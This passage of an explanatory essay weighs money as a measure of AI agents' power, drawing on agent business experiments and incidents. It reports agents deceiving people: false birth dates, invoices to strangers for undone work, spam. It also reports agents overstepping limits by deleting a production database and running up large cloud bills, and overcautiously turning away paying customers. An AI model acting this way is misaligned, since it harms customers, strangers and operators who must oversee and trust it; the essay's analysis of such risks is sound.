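The outflow bound already includes credit attached to an agent's account, such as a card's credit line. It leaves out credit the agent could get elsewhere, such as from a supplier that lets it order goods now and pay in 30 days.

An agent can also borrow from its customers. During the happy hour, the vending machine's agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to give $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Andon Labs describes the offer as effectively a loan on abysmal terms. If the customer had paid in cash, the shop's balance would have risen by $1,000 while its debts rose by $50,000, and a measure based on the balance would have shown only the $1,000 gain. Instead, the agent let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, leaving the shop with a loss that Andon Labs puts at $49,000.

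The most extreme form of borrowing is a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. The borrower's program receives the tokens, uses them, and returns them with a fee. A blockchain carries out every step of a transaction or none of them, so if the borrower hasn't repaid the full amount by the last step, the whole transaction fails and the record of who owns the tokens doesn't change. A lending program can therefore offer millions of dollars without collateral or a credit check.

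An agent with $50 could borrow $10 million this way, buy a token on one exchange, sell it at a slightly higher price on another, and repay the loan plus a fee of, say, $5,000. If $20 remained after all costs, the agent's balance would rise from $50 to $70. An operator who compared only the balances before and after the transaction would not see that the agent had controlled $10 million in between. The blockchain records the loan, but the operator would find it there only afterwards.

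Even brief control of borrowed money can do great harm. In April 2022, an attacker used about $1 billion in flash loans to gain a two-thirds majority in Beanstalk, a stablecoin project whose participants could vote to move its funds. The attacker voted to take the funds, repaid the loans and kept roughly $76 million.

Flash loans are no use for most goals, because the borrower must return the money in the same transaction and so can't spend it on a train ticket or a month's server rental. They are also a poor measure of how powerful one agent is compared with another. The maximum loan depends on how much the lending programs hold, so it is the same for an agent with $50 as for one with $5 million. The agents may still differ in whether their wallets can run any program on the blockchain and whether they can write a program that makes good use of the loan. A wallet rule that adds up transfers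 might count only a small fee, so an operator who wants to rule out flash loans should restrict which programs the wallet can use.

### Trading on someone else's capital

Financial firms gave software the authority to commit large sums long before language models existed. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how an automated system at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders while processing 212 small customer orders on 1 August 2012. In about 45 minutes, the system completed 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

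A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and the new orders activated old code that Knight had left there. That code no longer registered when the system had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders. Knight's staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which activated the old code there too. The system had no goal of its own, and nobody had hijacked it.

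Knight could trade $6.65 billion of shares because a market accepts a broker's order before any money changes hands. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) generally gave buyers and sellers three business days to settle a trade. A measure of payments would have shown almost nothing that morning, even though the firm had already committed to the trades.

The Knight account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, and the system traded more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so employees had to know them. Some trading groups had their own limits, but these didn't count orders sent to the market but not yet filled.

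An SEC regulation known as the market access rule, which had been in force for about a year, already required better controls from brokers with direct access to a market. Brokers must set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and reject any order that would exceed them. They must also block orders that have an abnormal price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

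The rule is a good model for AI agents because it limits commitments when the software makes them, not when the money leaves. Its effectiveness still depends on how brokers apply it. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists failings such as unreasonable thresholds, temporary increases in limits without procedures to reverse them, and separate control systems that nobody considers together. A company with several AI agents could easily make the same mistakes.

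The likely loss on a trading position differs from its size. Knight lost about 7 per cent of its $6.65 billion in positions. A buyer of ordinary shares can lose at most the purchase price. But someone who sells borrowed shares has to buy them back at a price that could rise without limit, so capping the size of those sales doesn't set a maximum loss.

### Correcting the outflow bound

A better measure of what an agent could cost its principal adds three amounts to the outflow bound:

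Corrected bound = outflow bound + outside credit + open commitments + pricing loss

Outside credit is what the agent could borrow beyond the credit already in the outflow bound. Open commitments are what the principal could owe under contracts, orders and trades that the agent has made or could make in the period. Pricing loss is the most the agent could give up through low prices, discounts, refunds and store credit. The outflow bound and the open commitments both count in full because, in the worst case, the agent spends all the money in its account on something else and the principal still has to pay what it owes under the open commitments.

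Suppose a shop's agent has a wallet with $1,000 and no automatic refills. The company's main account pays for refunds and contracts. For the next thirty days, the calculation might look like this:

| | Amount | Can the operator know it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Outflow bound | $1,000 | Yes, from the balance and the enforced limits |
| Unused credit with a supplier | $2,000 | Yes, if the agent can't obtain credit elsewhere |
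| Contracts already signed | $600 | Yes, if somebody keeps a complete list |
| Stock the agent could give away, at cost | $800 | Yes, from the inventory |
| Past sales the agent could refund | $1,500 | Yes, from the sales records |
| New contracts | No fixed limit | Only if a person must sign, or the other party can check the agent's limit |
| Promises of goods not in stock | No fixed limit | Only if the shop's system enforces minimum prices and maximum quantities |

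The known amounts add up to $5,900, almost six times the balance. The last two rows could matter far more, as the happy hour orders did. An operator who can't put a figure on them should record "no limit", because leaving them out would count them as zero. Courts may refuse to enforce the wildest promises, but an operator can't know beforehand exactly which ones.

The operator can replace most of these unknowns with figures by restricting what the agent may do. If a person must sign every contract and the checkout blocks sales below cost and sales of out-of-stock items, the last two rows fall to zero, and so does the $800 of stock the agent could give away. The corrected bound is then $5,100. Contracts like the one for onions need a maximum payment in their terms, and a trading agent needs limits that count unfilled orders as well as completed trades.

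Flash loans don't fit into the sum. If the agent fails to repay one, the loan never takes effect, and the principal may lose only a small transaction fee. But a loan that succeeds can give the agent control of millions of dollars at other people's expense. Adding only the fee to the sum would hide that power, and adding the full loan would greatly overstate the principal's possible loss. It makes more sense to record separately whether the agent's wallet can take out flash loans.

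## What the same budget achieves in different hands

The corrected bound estimates what an agent could cost its principal, but not what the agent could achieve with the money. Two agents with $1,000 each, the same card and the same limits have the same outflow bound, but they may differ in conversion, the step from money to results. One might build a small business with the money while the other spends it all on advertisements that nobody clicks.

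### Equal incomes and unequal capabilities

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made this argument about people in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*. John Rawls had proposed comparing how well off people are by their shares of "primary goods", such as income, rights and opportunities, which are useful whatever a person's plans. These goods play much the same role in Rawls's theory as all-purpose resources do in Tarsney's account of power. Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Someone who can't walk may have the same income as a neighbour but need to spend much of it on getting around, and someone in a cold climate needs more money to stay warm. Sen concluded that a person's advantage depends on the relationship between the person and the goods, not on the goods alone.

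In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen put the argument into a formula:

b = f(c(x))

The goods a person has are x, and c(x) is what those goods offer to anyone, such as the transport a bicycle offers. The function f is one way this person could use the goods, and b is what the person manages to do or be as a result. A person's capability set contains every result they could reach with any goods they can obtain and any way they can use them. Two people with equal incomes who face the same prices can obtain the same goods, but their capability sets differ if only one of them can ride a bicycle.

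The same step can go into the shopping version of power, which averages the best available score over many goals:

Power(m, F) = E[max u(f(c(x)))] subject to p·x ≤ m and f in F

F is the set of ways an agent can use what it buys. The money m limits what the agent can buy but doesn't affect F. Using the earlier version of the formula amounted to assuming that every agent has the same F.

Sen accepted that an index of primary goods might work quite well if people were very similar. The same condition seems to apply to AI agents. A company with fifty copies of one model, all with the same tools and logins, can rank their power by spending authority with some confidence. The ranking becomes less reliable when the company adds an agent with a different model or better access.

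For an AI agent, F depends mainly on skill, tools, access and time. Suppose several booking agents each have $50, and the ordinary fare to Leeds is $60. A skilled agent might notice that separate tickets for two parts of the journey cost $41 in total. Another might have a browser that lets it compare sellers, or a login to a company account with a 20 per cent discount. An agent with a week's notice might find a cheap advance fare that would be sold out by the day of travel. An agent with none of these advantages can't get anyone to Leeds with the same $50.

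The analogy with people is imperfect because an operator can replace an agent's model in an afternoon, whereas many of the differences Sen had in mind, such as age, disability and climate, are hard to change.

### Fifteen businesses with $1,000 each

Andon Labs came close to testing conversion directly at the end of 2026. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The businesses launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

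In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), every business had the same tools: a browser, an email address, web hosting, a US bank account with a debit card, and a way to take payments through Stripe. The agents could start sub-agents but could not approach strangers to make sales. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. Humans weren't supposed to help, although the agents could evidently ask them to.

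All fifteen businesses lost money. In the table, spending is each model's revenue plus its losses, divided by five.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Total revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Average spending per business | $89 | $342 | $282 |
| Revenue per dollar spent | $0 | $0.41 | $0.09 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
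| Smallest and largest loss | $18, $254 | $95, $503 | $130, $311 |

Fable earned most of its revenue from two businesses. One took in $338 from two orders for same-day funeral programmes, and the other took in $316 from four orders for the energy-code reports that builders need for permits. Fable's other five sales brought in about $44 in total. All twelve sales in the benchmark came through Google Ads.

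Together, the fifteen businesses lost $2,742 of their $15,000. The true loss was larger, because this figure leaves out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish.

Five businesses per model is a small sample, and single businesses strongly affected the averages. Astra's Gathered Portrait lost $254, more than the other four Astra businesses combined, and the funeral business accounted for half of Fable's losses. The difference in sales looks more reliable than the difference in losses, since Fable found customers for four of its five businesses, Neon for one and Astra for none. The test took place just before Christmas, which may have helped a business like Fable's Santa Picked Up and hurt others.

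### Why the least active model lost the least

If a business spends S dollars and gets back r dollars of revenue for each dollar spent, then

Loss = S × (1 − r)

Astra came first even though its r was zero, the worst possible, because it spent so little. Fable had by far the best r, at 0.41, but it spent almost four times as much as Astra and lost more. As long as r stays below 1, every extra dollar spent adds to the loss, so an agent that did nothing for the 77 hours would have lost nothing and finished ahead of all three models.

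Astra came fairly close to doing this. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, wouldn't agree to a website's terms of service for any of its businesses, and asked for human help 21 times. It took the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese technology press report, Andon Labs described Astra's winning strategy as a calculation that doing nothing would be most profitable, but added that Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

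The pessimism was correct for these 77 hours, but perhaps only just. Fable turned 1.7 per cent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. Fable's 11 sales imply roughly 650 clicks. At the human rate, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales and, at the same average price, about $1,640 of revenue. Fable's five businesses spent about $1,710, and the extra orders would have added fulfilment costs, so they would probably still have lost money. The calculation fits Andon Labs' view that the models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

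Three days may also be too short for spending to pay off. A business that pays for a website and advertising on the first day records the full cost immediately, but some of the customers might not arrive until the second week. A longer test could have reversed the order of Astra and Fable, though it could also have given Fable more time to lose money.

### Why profit is a poor measure of power

MMM-Bench measured only how well the models made a profit. Power also includes the ability to achieve other goals, and succeeding at many of them means losing money. Fable's five businesses attracted hundreds of strangers to new websites and persuaded some of them to pay. If the aim had been to spread a rumour or collect personal details, the same campaign might have been cheap at $203 per business.

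The scores also mix what a model can do with what it is willing to do. Neon completed tasks itself that the other models passed to a human, twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. Ordinary customers have good reason to prefer Fable's attitude, but its refusal is little evidence of whether it could have filled in the form. An operator worried about a hijacked agent can't rely on the model's scruples, just as it can't rely on a spending limit that exists only in the model's instructions.

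An experiment with fewer rules shows that profit can leave out much of what an agent does with its budget. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven models had $300, an unlocked Mac mini and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned anything.

They behaved very differently. Muse chose to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from Hacker News, a technology forum, and sent so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that the providers blocked them, so it began sending invoices through Stripe instead, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done.

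Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, so nobody can tell how many people would have paid. But Qwen had invoiced people for about forty times its starting budget, and this didn't show up in its revenue, which was the same as Muse's. The outflow bound wouldn't have captured it either, because an invoice is a request for incoming payment. MMM-Bench's ban on approaching strangers probably prevented similar behaviour there, so its results may be partly due to good rules and not just well-behaved models.

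An agent's own budget can also be a misleading measure of what it consumes. In this experiment, the seven agents had $2,100 between them and spent about $360 of it on real-world transactions, while running the models cost around $2,800.

### A simulated year with $500

In a real business, it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from the model, because nobody can run the same three days again. A simulation can give every model the same customers, suppliers and starting balance, and repeat the test several times.

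Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for one year. The agent searches for wholesalers, negotiates by email, moves stock from storage into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to substitute other goods, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

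These were some of the results in late September 2026:

| Rank | Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | 31 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | 22 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | 22 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 | 19 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | $8,314 ± $1,084 | 17 |
| 10 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 ± $373 | 15 |

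The top model ended with more than twice as much money as the tenth, and another 53 models ranked lower. A model could probably do much better than the leader. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in a year. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that.

Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at getting low prices, by bargaining or by finding better suppliers. If one agent pays $1.50 for a can of drink and another talks the same supplier down to $1, the second agent can buy 50 per cent more cans with the same budget.

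Because the conditions are the same for every model, large gaps in the table are good evidence that the models differ in how well they turn money into more money. A small gap, such as the $245 between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, is not good evidence of a difference, because it is far smaller than the margin on either score.

The simulation is less informative about what would happen with real customers. Models may notice that they are in a simulation and behave differently, as ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* points out in its summary of Andon Labs' work. Real deployments avoid this problem, but researchers can't reproduce them. Andon Labs' compromise is a "digital clone", a simulation that starts as a copy of a real business at a particular moment. In principle, researchers could give several models the same shop with the same money and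 compare what each does next.

The OpenAI results show why one score isn't enough to judge how well a model turns money into results in general. GPT-6 Astra earned the most in the simulation, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in MMM-Bench. Besides the change in model version, the tests themselves differ. A vending machine comes with a product and a location, while MMM-Bench required the models to invent a business and sign up for services on the open web. A model that negotiates well with wholesalers can still fail to sell anything because it won't accept a website's terms of service.

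### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs has also given agents larger sums and physical premises. It gave the agent Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices, suppliers and customer relations, while human attendants greet visitors and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

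Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed the applicants and hired two full-time workers. This is perhaps the clearest case of an agent using money to overcome its own limitations, because it could hire people for physical tasks it couldn't do itself, such as lifting boxes. Luna was less good at organising work schedules, and it placed some large, unnecessary orders. Soon after the opening, it predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

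Andon Labs signed a lease for a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget of about $21,000 and full authority over operations, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). When the café needed a barista, Mona posted the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers without help, according to Fortune (2026).

Mona's purchases were odder. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

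The supplier delivered the eggs and tomatoes Mona ordered, which are normal purchases for a café, so a payment log wouldn't show that the money had been wasted. It was wasted because Mona didn't know what the staff knew about the kitchen. An equally capable agent that asked them before ordering could have got more from the same budget.

According to ZenML, the café lost $6,000 while Google's Gemini was running it, and Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with GPT. That loss is more than a quarter of the original budget. It doesn't necessarily contradict PYMNTS's positive headline, because a café can have plenty of customers and still spend more than they bring in.

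Both agents' results depended on support that their budgets don't include. Humans provided the lease in both cities. In San Francisco, Andon Labs is the workers' formal employer and guarantees their pay and legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Fortune notes that the company qualified that promise with "For now".

An agent with $100,000 in an anonymous blockchain wallet would have as much money as Luna and could perhaps hire freelancers online. But it would have trouble renting a shop or employing full-time staff, because software can't be a tenant or an employer and no company would sign on its behalf. Some of what Luna can do with its $100,000 therefore depends on Andon Labs' willingness to sign leases and employment contracts. Andon Labs' role also limits Luna, which can choose whom to recruit but can't leave its workers unpaid by running out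 of money.

### A comparison with countries

Experiments with AI agents cover a few businesses and, at most, a few months of real trading. Countries offer a longer record of how well resources predict results. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that scholars often mismeasure national power because they count a country's resources without subtracting its costs.

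Gross indicators, such as gross domestic product (GDP) or military spending, count everything a country produces or spends. Beckley preferred net resources, what remains after the country has paid to police, protect and provide for its own people. A poor country with a huge population may produce a great deal but have little left over. Nineteenth-century China, for example, had a larger economy than Britain but lost both Opium Wars.

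Records of net resources don't go back far enough for a long historical comparison, so Beckley used a rough substitute:

Net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person

Suppose one country produces 1,000 units with 100 people and another produces 600 units with 10 people. The first has the higher GDP, but its output per person is 10, compared with 60 for the second. Multiplying GDP by output per person gives the first country a score of 10,000 and the second a score of 36,000.

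Beckley tested the indicators on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years, and the net measure predicted the outcomes more accurately than the gross ones. He also substituted his own measure of power into recent statistical studies from leading journals, which improved the fit in most of them.

This is good evidence that the total amount of money is not the best available predictor even in contests between states, where resources matter a great deal. Totals still predict many outcomes, though, and subtracting costs doesn't explain every exception. The United States lost to North Vietnam despite being far richer on either measure. Beckley's formula also combines two factors that are worth separating for AI agents. Output per person is high partly because a country has fewer people to support for each unit it produces, which is a matter of costs, and partly because its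 people and institutions are productive, which is closer to conversion.

Costs can change how two agents compare. Suppose a shop's agent has $100,000 but needs $70,000 of it for this year's rent and wages, while another agent has $50,000 and no obligations. The shop's agent has twice as much money but only $30,000 free to spend. The $30,000 and $50,000 figures are probably better for predicting what each agent will achieve in normal operation.

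Subtracting the rent and wages makes sense when forecasting an agent's ordinary performance, but a worst-case safety estimate should use the full $100,000, because a hijacked agent could leave those bills unpaid and spend all of it.

Applying Beckley's multiplication to agents, by scoring each one as its budget times its model's results per dollar, would rely on two questionable assumptions. On the Vending-Bench 2 figures, $1,000 with GPT-6 Astra would score about 31,000, slightly more than $2,000 with GPT-5.6 Terra. This assumes that doubling the starting money doubles the result, which is doubtful for a single vending machine with limited space. It also assumes that a model's skill at running the machine carries over to other tasks, which OpenAI's results in the two Andon Labs tests give reason to doubt.

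### How far a budget predicts results

A budget predicts results best when the agent has little to do except pay. If a ticket costs $60 everywhere and any agent can complete the booking, whether an agent can get the ticket depends only on whether it has $60. A budget also helps predict results when differences in scale are large. However skilled the café's agent is, it can't buy $100,000 worth of equipment outright with $21,000, although it might lease some.

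When the agent has to find sellers, negotiate, persuade people or choose what to buy, the budget is a much weaker guide to what it can achieve. In MMM-Bench, the same $1,000 budget produced between $0 and $338 in revenue, and two businesses run by the same model could differ almost as much as two run by different models. In Vending-Bench 2, every model started with $500, but one finished with $15,515 and another with $7,343.

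The agents in both tests had equal budgets, so the results can't show how much more each model would have achieved with ten times as much money. A useful experiment would vary both the budget and the model, for example by giving two models $100, $1,000 and $10,000 each in the same simulated business. If the weaker model did worse with $10,000 than the stronger one did with $1,000, ranking them by budget would be badly wrong. If the budget mattered more than the choice of model, money would look like a considerably better measure of power than it does now.

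### The same limit after a model upgrade

Companies tend to set a spending limit when they deploy an agent and may then leave it alone for months, during which the model behind the agent can change. On Vending-Bench 2, GPT-5.5 turned $500 into $7,524, GPT-5.6 Sol turned it into $9,619 and GPT-6 Astra turned it into $15,515. Switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra would therefore roughly double what an agent could earn from $500, at least in this simulation, without any change to its balance or limits.

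Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the scores of models that were the best when released and found that the top score rose by $822 a month. That is almost $10,000 more each year from the same $500. The trend covers only record-holders in one simulated business, so it doesn't show how fast every agent becomes more powerful. Some upgrades, such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 5, hardly matter. For an agent that only buys fixed-price train tickets, even a much better model may change nothing.

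The earlier example with four goals shows how an upgrade raises power when prices are negotiable. An agent with $100 could send a parcel for $50 but couldn't afford a market report for $400, so its power was 1/4. Suppose a new model can persuade the seller to accept $90 for last month's edition, which serves the goal just as well. The agent's power rises to 2/4, but its monetary count is still $100, so the count fails the rise test.

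An upgrade may reduce risk even as it increases power, because a newer model might be harder to hijack or less likely to misunderstand its instructions. Anthropic's office shop made fewer bad deals in its second phase, when it had newer models as well as better tools and procedures. If every agent in a market gets better at negotiating, each may gain less than it would have if it alone had improved. Price wars break out in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the simulation in which several agents sell at the same location.

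Halving the budget of an agent that has become twice as effective would keep its power constant only if results were proportional to money. A skilled agent that starts with $250 instead of $500 might fill its vending machine a few weeks later but finish the year with almost the same balance. The agent that can buy the report for $90 can still do so under a $90 limit, but not under an $89 one. To find out what a limit allows, an operator therefore has to test the new model with that amount of money, preferably on several kinds of task.

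Many companies have no procedure that would prompt such a test. A company that follows Fireblocks' advice on changing a wallet's rules needs two approvals to raise an agent's limit from $500 to $600, but may need none to switch the agent to a model that can do twice as much with $500.

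## Capacities that cost nothing and leave no payment record

An agent can do a good deal without spending anything. It can write to people, publish a web page, run free software or use a password it already has. None of this produces a payment, so an operator who watches only balances, spending limits and payment logs won't see it.

A monetary count can omit a capacity for four reasons. The capacity may come from something free, such as email, public data or open-source software. It may come from something that isn't for sale, such as a manager's authority or a customer's trust. Somebody else may pay for it, as a company usually does for the servers its agent uses. Or it may be a skill of the agent itself. The remedy depends on the reason. The operator can find the bill if somebody else pays, but there is no bill for something that isn't for sale. In many cases, more than one reason applies.

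### Asking strangers for money

AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives AI agents their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat, and has them pursue a goal while the public watches. In spring 2025, Sage told four agents to raise as much money for charity as they could. They worked about two hours a day for 30 days and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*.

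The agents raised money mostly by asking for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most effective of them, set up a donation page, opened a Twitter account, answered questions from the public, sent out a press release and posted on a forum. None of this costs money, and the donations wouldn't show up in an agent's balance either, because they were for the charities.

The agents weren't especially good at fundraising. Reddit suspended one of them for being a bot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a thank-you email to donors, then made up an address to send it to. Several agents spent much of their time on progress reports until the organisers urged them to do something else.

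It's also unclear how much of the $1,984 the agents raised through persuasion. Viewers could chat with them, and some may have given because the experiment was new and funny. A second campaign, for Doctors Without Borders in 2026, gives this explanation some support, because it used newer models but raised less. One of them, writing as gemini-3-1-pro, reported $320 from 12 donors in *$320 Raised for MSF!*, and the appeal page, *AI Village Turns 1*, showed $505 towards a goal of $5,000. However, the agents may have raised less because a new rule against unsolicited outreach meant they could ask fewer people.

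The organisers had good reason for that rule. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) recounts that in late 2025 the project's Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of them to invented addresses. On Christmas Day, an agent instructed to perform random acts of kindness emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his work. Pike was furious and said so publicly, and the organisers then told the agents to stop.

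That was only an instruction. Willison at first thought disabling the agents' email accounts would have been better, but then realised that an agent with a browser could open a free account elsewhere. A free service involves no payment, so the operator can't block it through the agent's wallet and has to restrict the agent's internet access instead, which is a much less precise control.

### Authority over a worker and a database

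In August 2026, Luna, the agent that manages the San Francisco shop Andon Market, decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The decision required no payment, and Andon Labs believes it was the first time an AI manager had fired a person. Under Luna's own staff handbook, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

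Luna played a smaller part in the dismissal than headlines suggested. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had lost track of the handbook and spent months giving warnings and arranging extra training. Andon Labs then asked it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit, which hinted fairly strongly at dismissal. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs, the worker's formal employer, reviewed and carried out the recommendation. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna thought a human should have the dismissal conversation with the worker.

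Andon Labs also replayed the situation with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict, and weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replay included the same hint, though, it is little evidence of what those models would have done without it.

Luna's everyday authority seems to have been patchy. Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026) reports that the same worker once asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the worker bought them anyway. A colleague told Pirate Wires that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" as a boss. By contrast, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day on matters such as prices, orders and staff schedules, most of them made without human input. Both descriptions could be true, since an agent can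 make many decisions that its staff don't take very seriously.

Luna's power over its staff depends on Andon Labs' willingness to act on its recommendations, just as many human managers depend on their employer's backing. Andon Labs could take this power away, or extend it to fifty more workers, without changing Luna's budget.

Access to a computer system works in much the same way. The support agent with no wallet was hypothetical, but a real case of the same problem occurred in April 2026, when a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage for PocketOS and its customers, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

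### When the bill goes to someone else

A login to a principal's existing account can give an agent far more spending power than a wallet. In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers, and a deadline for surveying a small network run by hobbyists. The agent decided it needed five very large servers and created the whole set-up several times. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. People who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

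The fault here is arguably in the operator's bookkeeping, not in the idea of counting money. The agent's spending authority included the AWS account as soon as it could order servers. The corrected bound should list those orders under open commitments, with "no limit" as the entry if no cap is enforced.

InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. After attackers stole its access keys, it was charged $14,000 for a single day, roughly a thousand times its usual monthly bill. Its past bills wouldn't have shown that the keys allowed so much spending.

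A payment record exists in these cases, but it arrives late. AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, and its budget alerts rely on the same data. Its activity log, which records actions instead of costs, shows a new server within minutes. An operator who wants to catch a runaway agent quickly should therefore monitor the activity log.

### A skill that can produce money

An agent's skill affects both what it can do with a budget and whether it needs one. In a 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much money AI agents could take by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. The researchers worked only with simulated copies of blockchains, so nobody lost any money.

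One test used smart contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended, so the models were probably not just remembering the attacks. Together, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 19 of the contracts and took up to $4.6 million in simulated funds. An agent with this ability and an agent without it could both have empty wallets and the same spending limit, so neither measure would distinguish them.

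However, the $4.6 million is an unreliable measure of the skill. Two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of it, and the researchers found that the amount taken depended mainly on how much the contract held. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one of those two contracts, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from it. That gap is better evidence of a difference in skill, because both models attacked the same contract with the same starting balance.

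The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so its profit would have been $218, which suggests the skill was barely worth using in late 2025. But halving the running cost would have raised the profit to $1,956, about nine times as much, and the researchers expected costs to fall quickly. The amount the best models could take from the 2025 contracts had also doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, though the researchers expected this growth to level off at some point.

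Each agent in the study started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. So the study doesn't show what an agent could take if it started with $50. Some of these agents may have needed starting money to make more, although an agent that can borrow might not need its own.

### Can an agent do much without money?

These cases are relevant to Denton's claim that, in today's global economy, an AI system with no financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale". Denton works in payment operations at the Bank of England but was giving a personal view.

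This is plausible when an agent has to build something or keep it running. Workers expect wages, sellers want payment before they ship, and a rented server shuts down if nobody pays for it. Denton adds that procurement and labour markets still mostly run through the regulated financial system, so an agent with only cryptocurrency would usually have to convert it. Even Andon Labs, which installed its vending machines to see what AI agents could do, charges those agents for physical tasks such as restocking.

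The AI Village results also support Denton's case. Four agents working for about 60 hours raised $1,984, or roughly $8 per agent per hour, before subtracting the cost of running the models. It would be hard to finance anything large at that rate.

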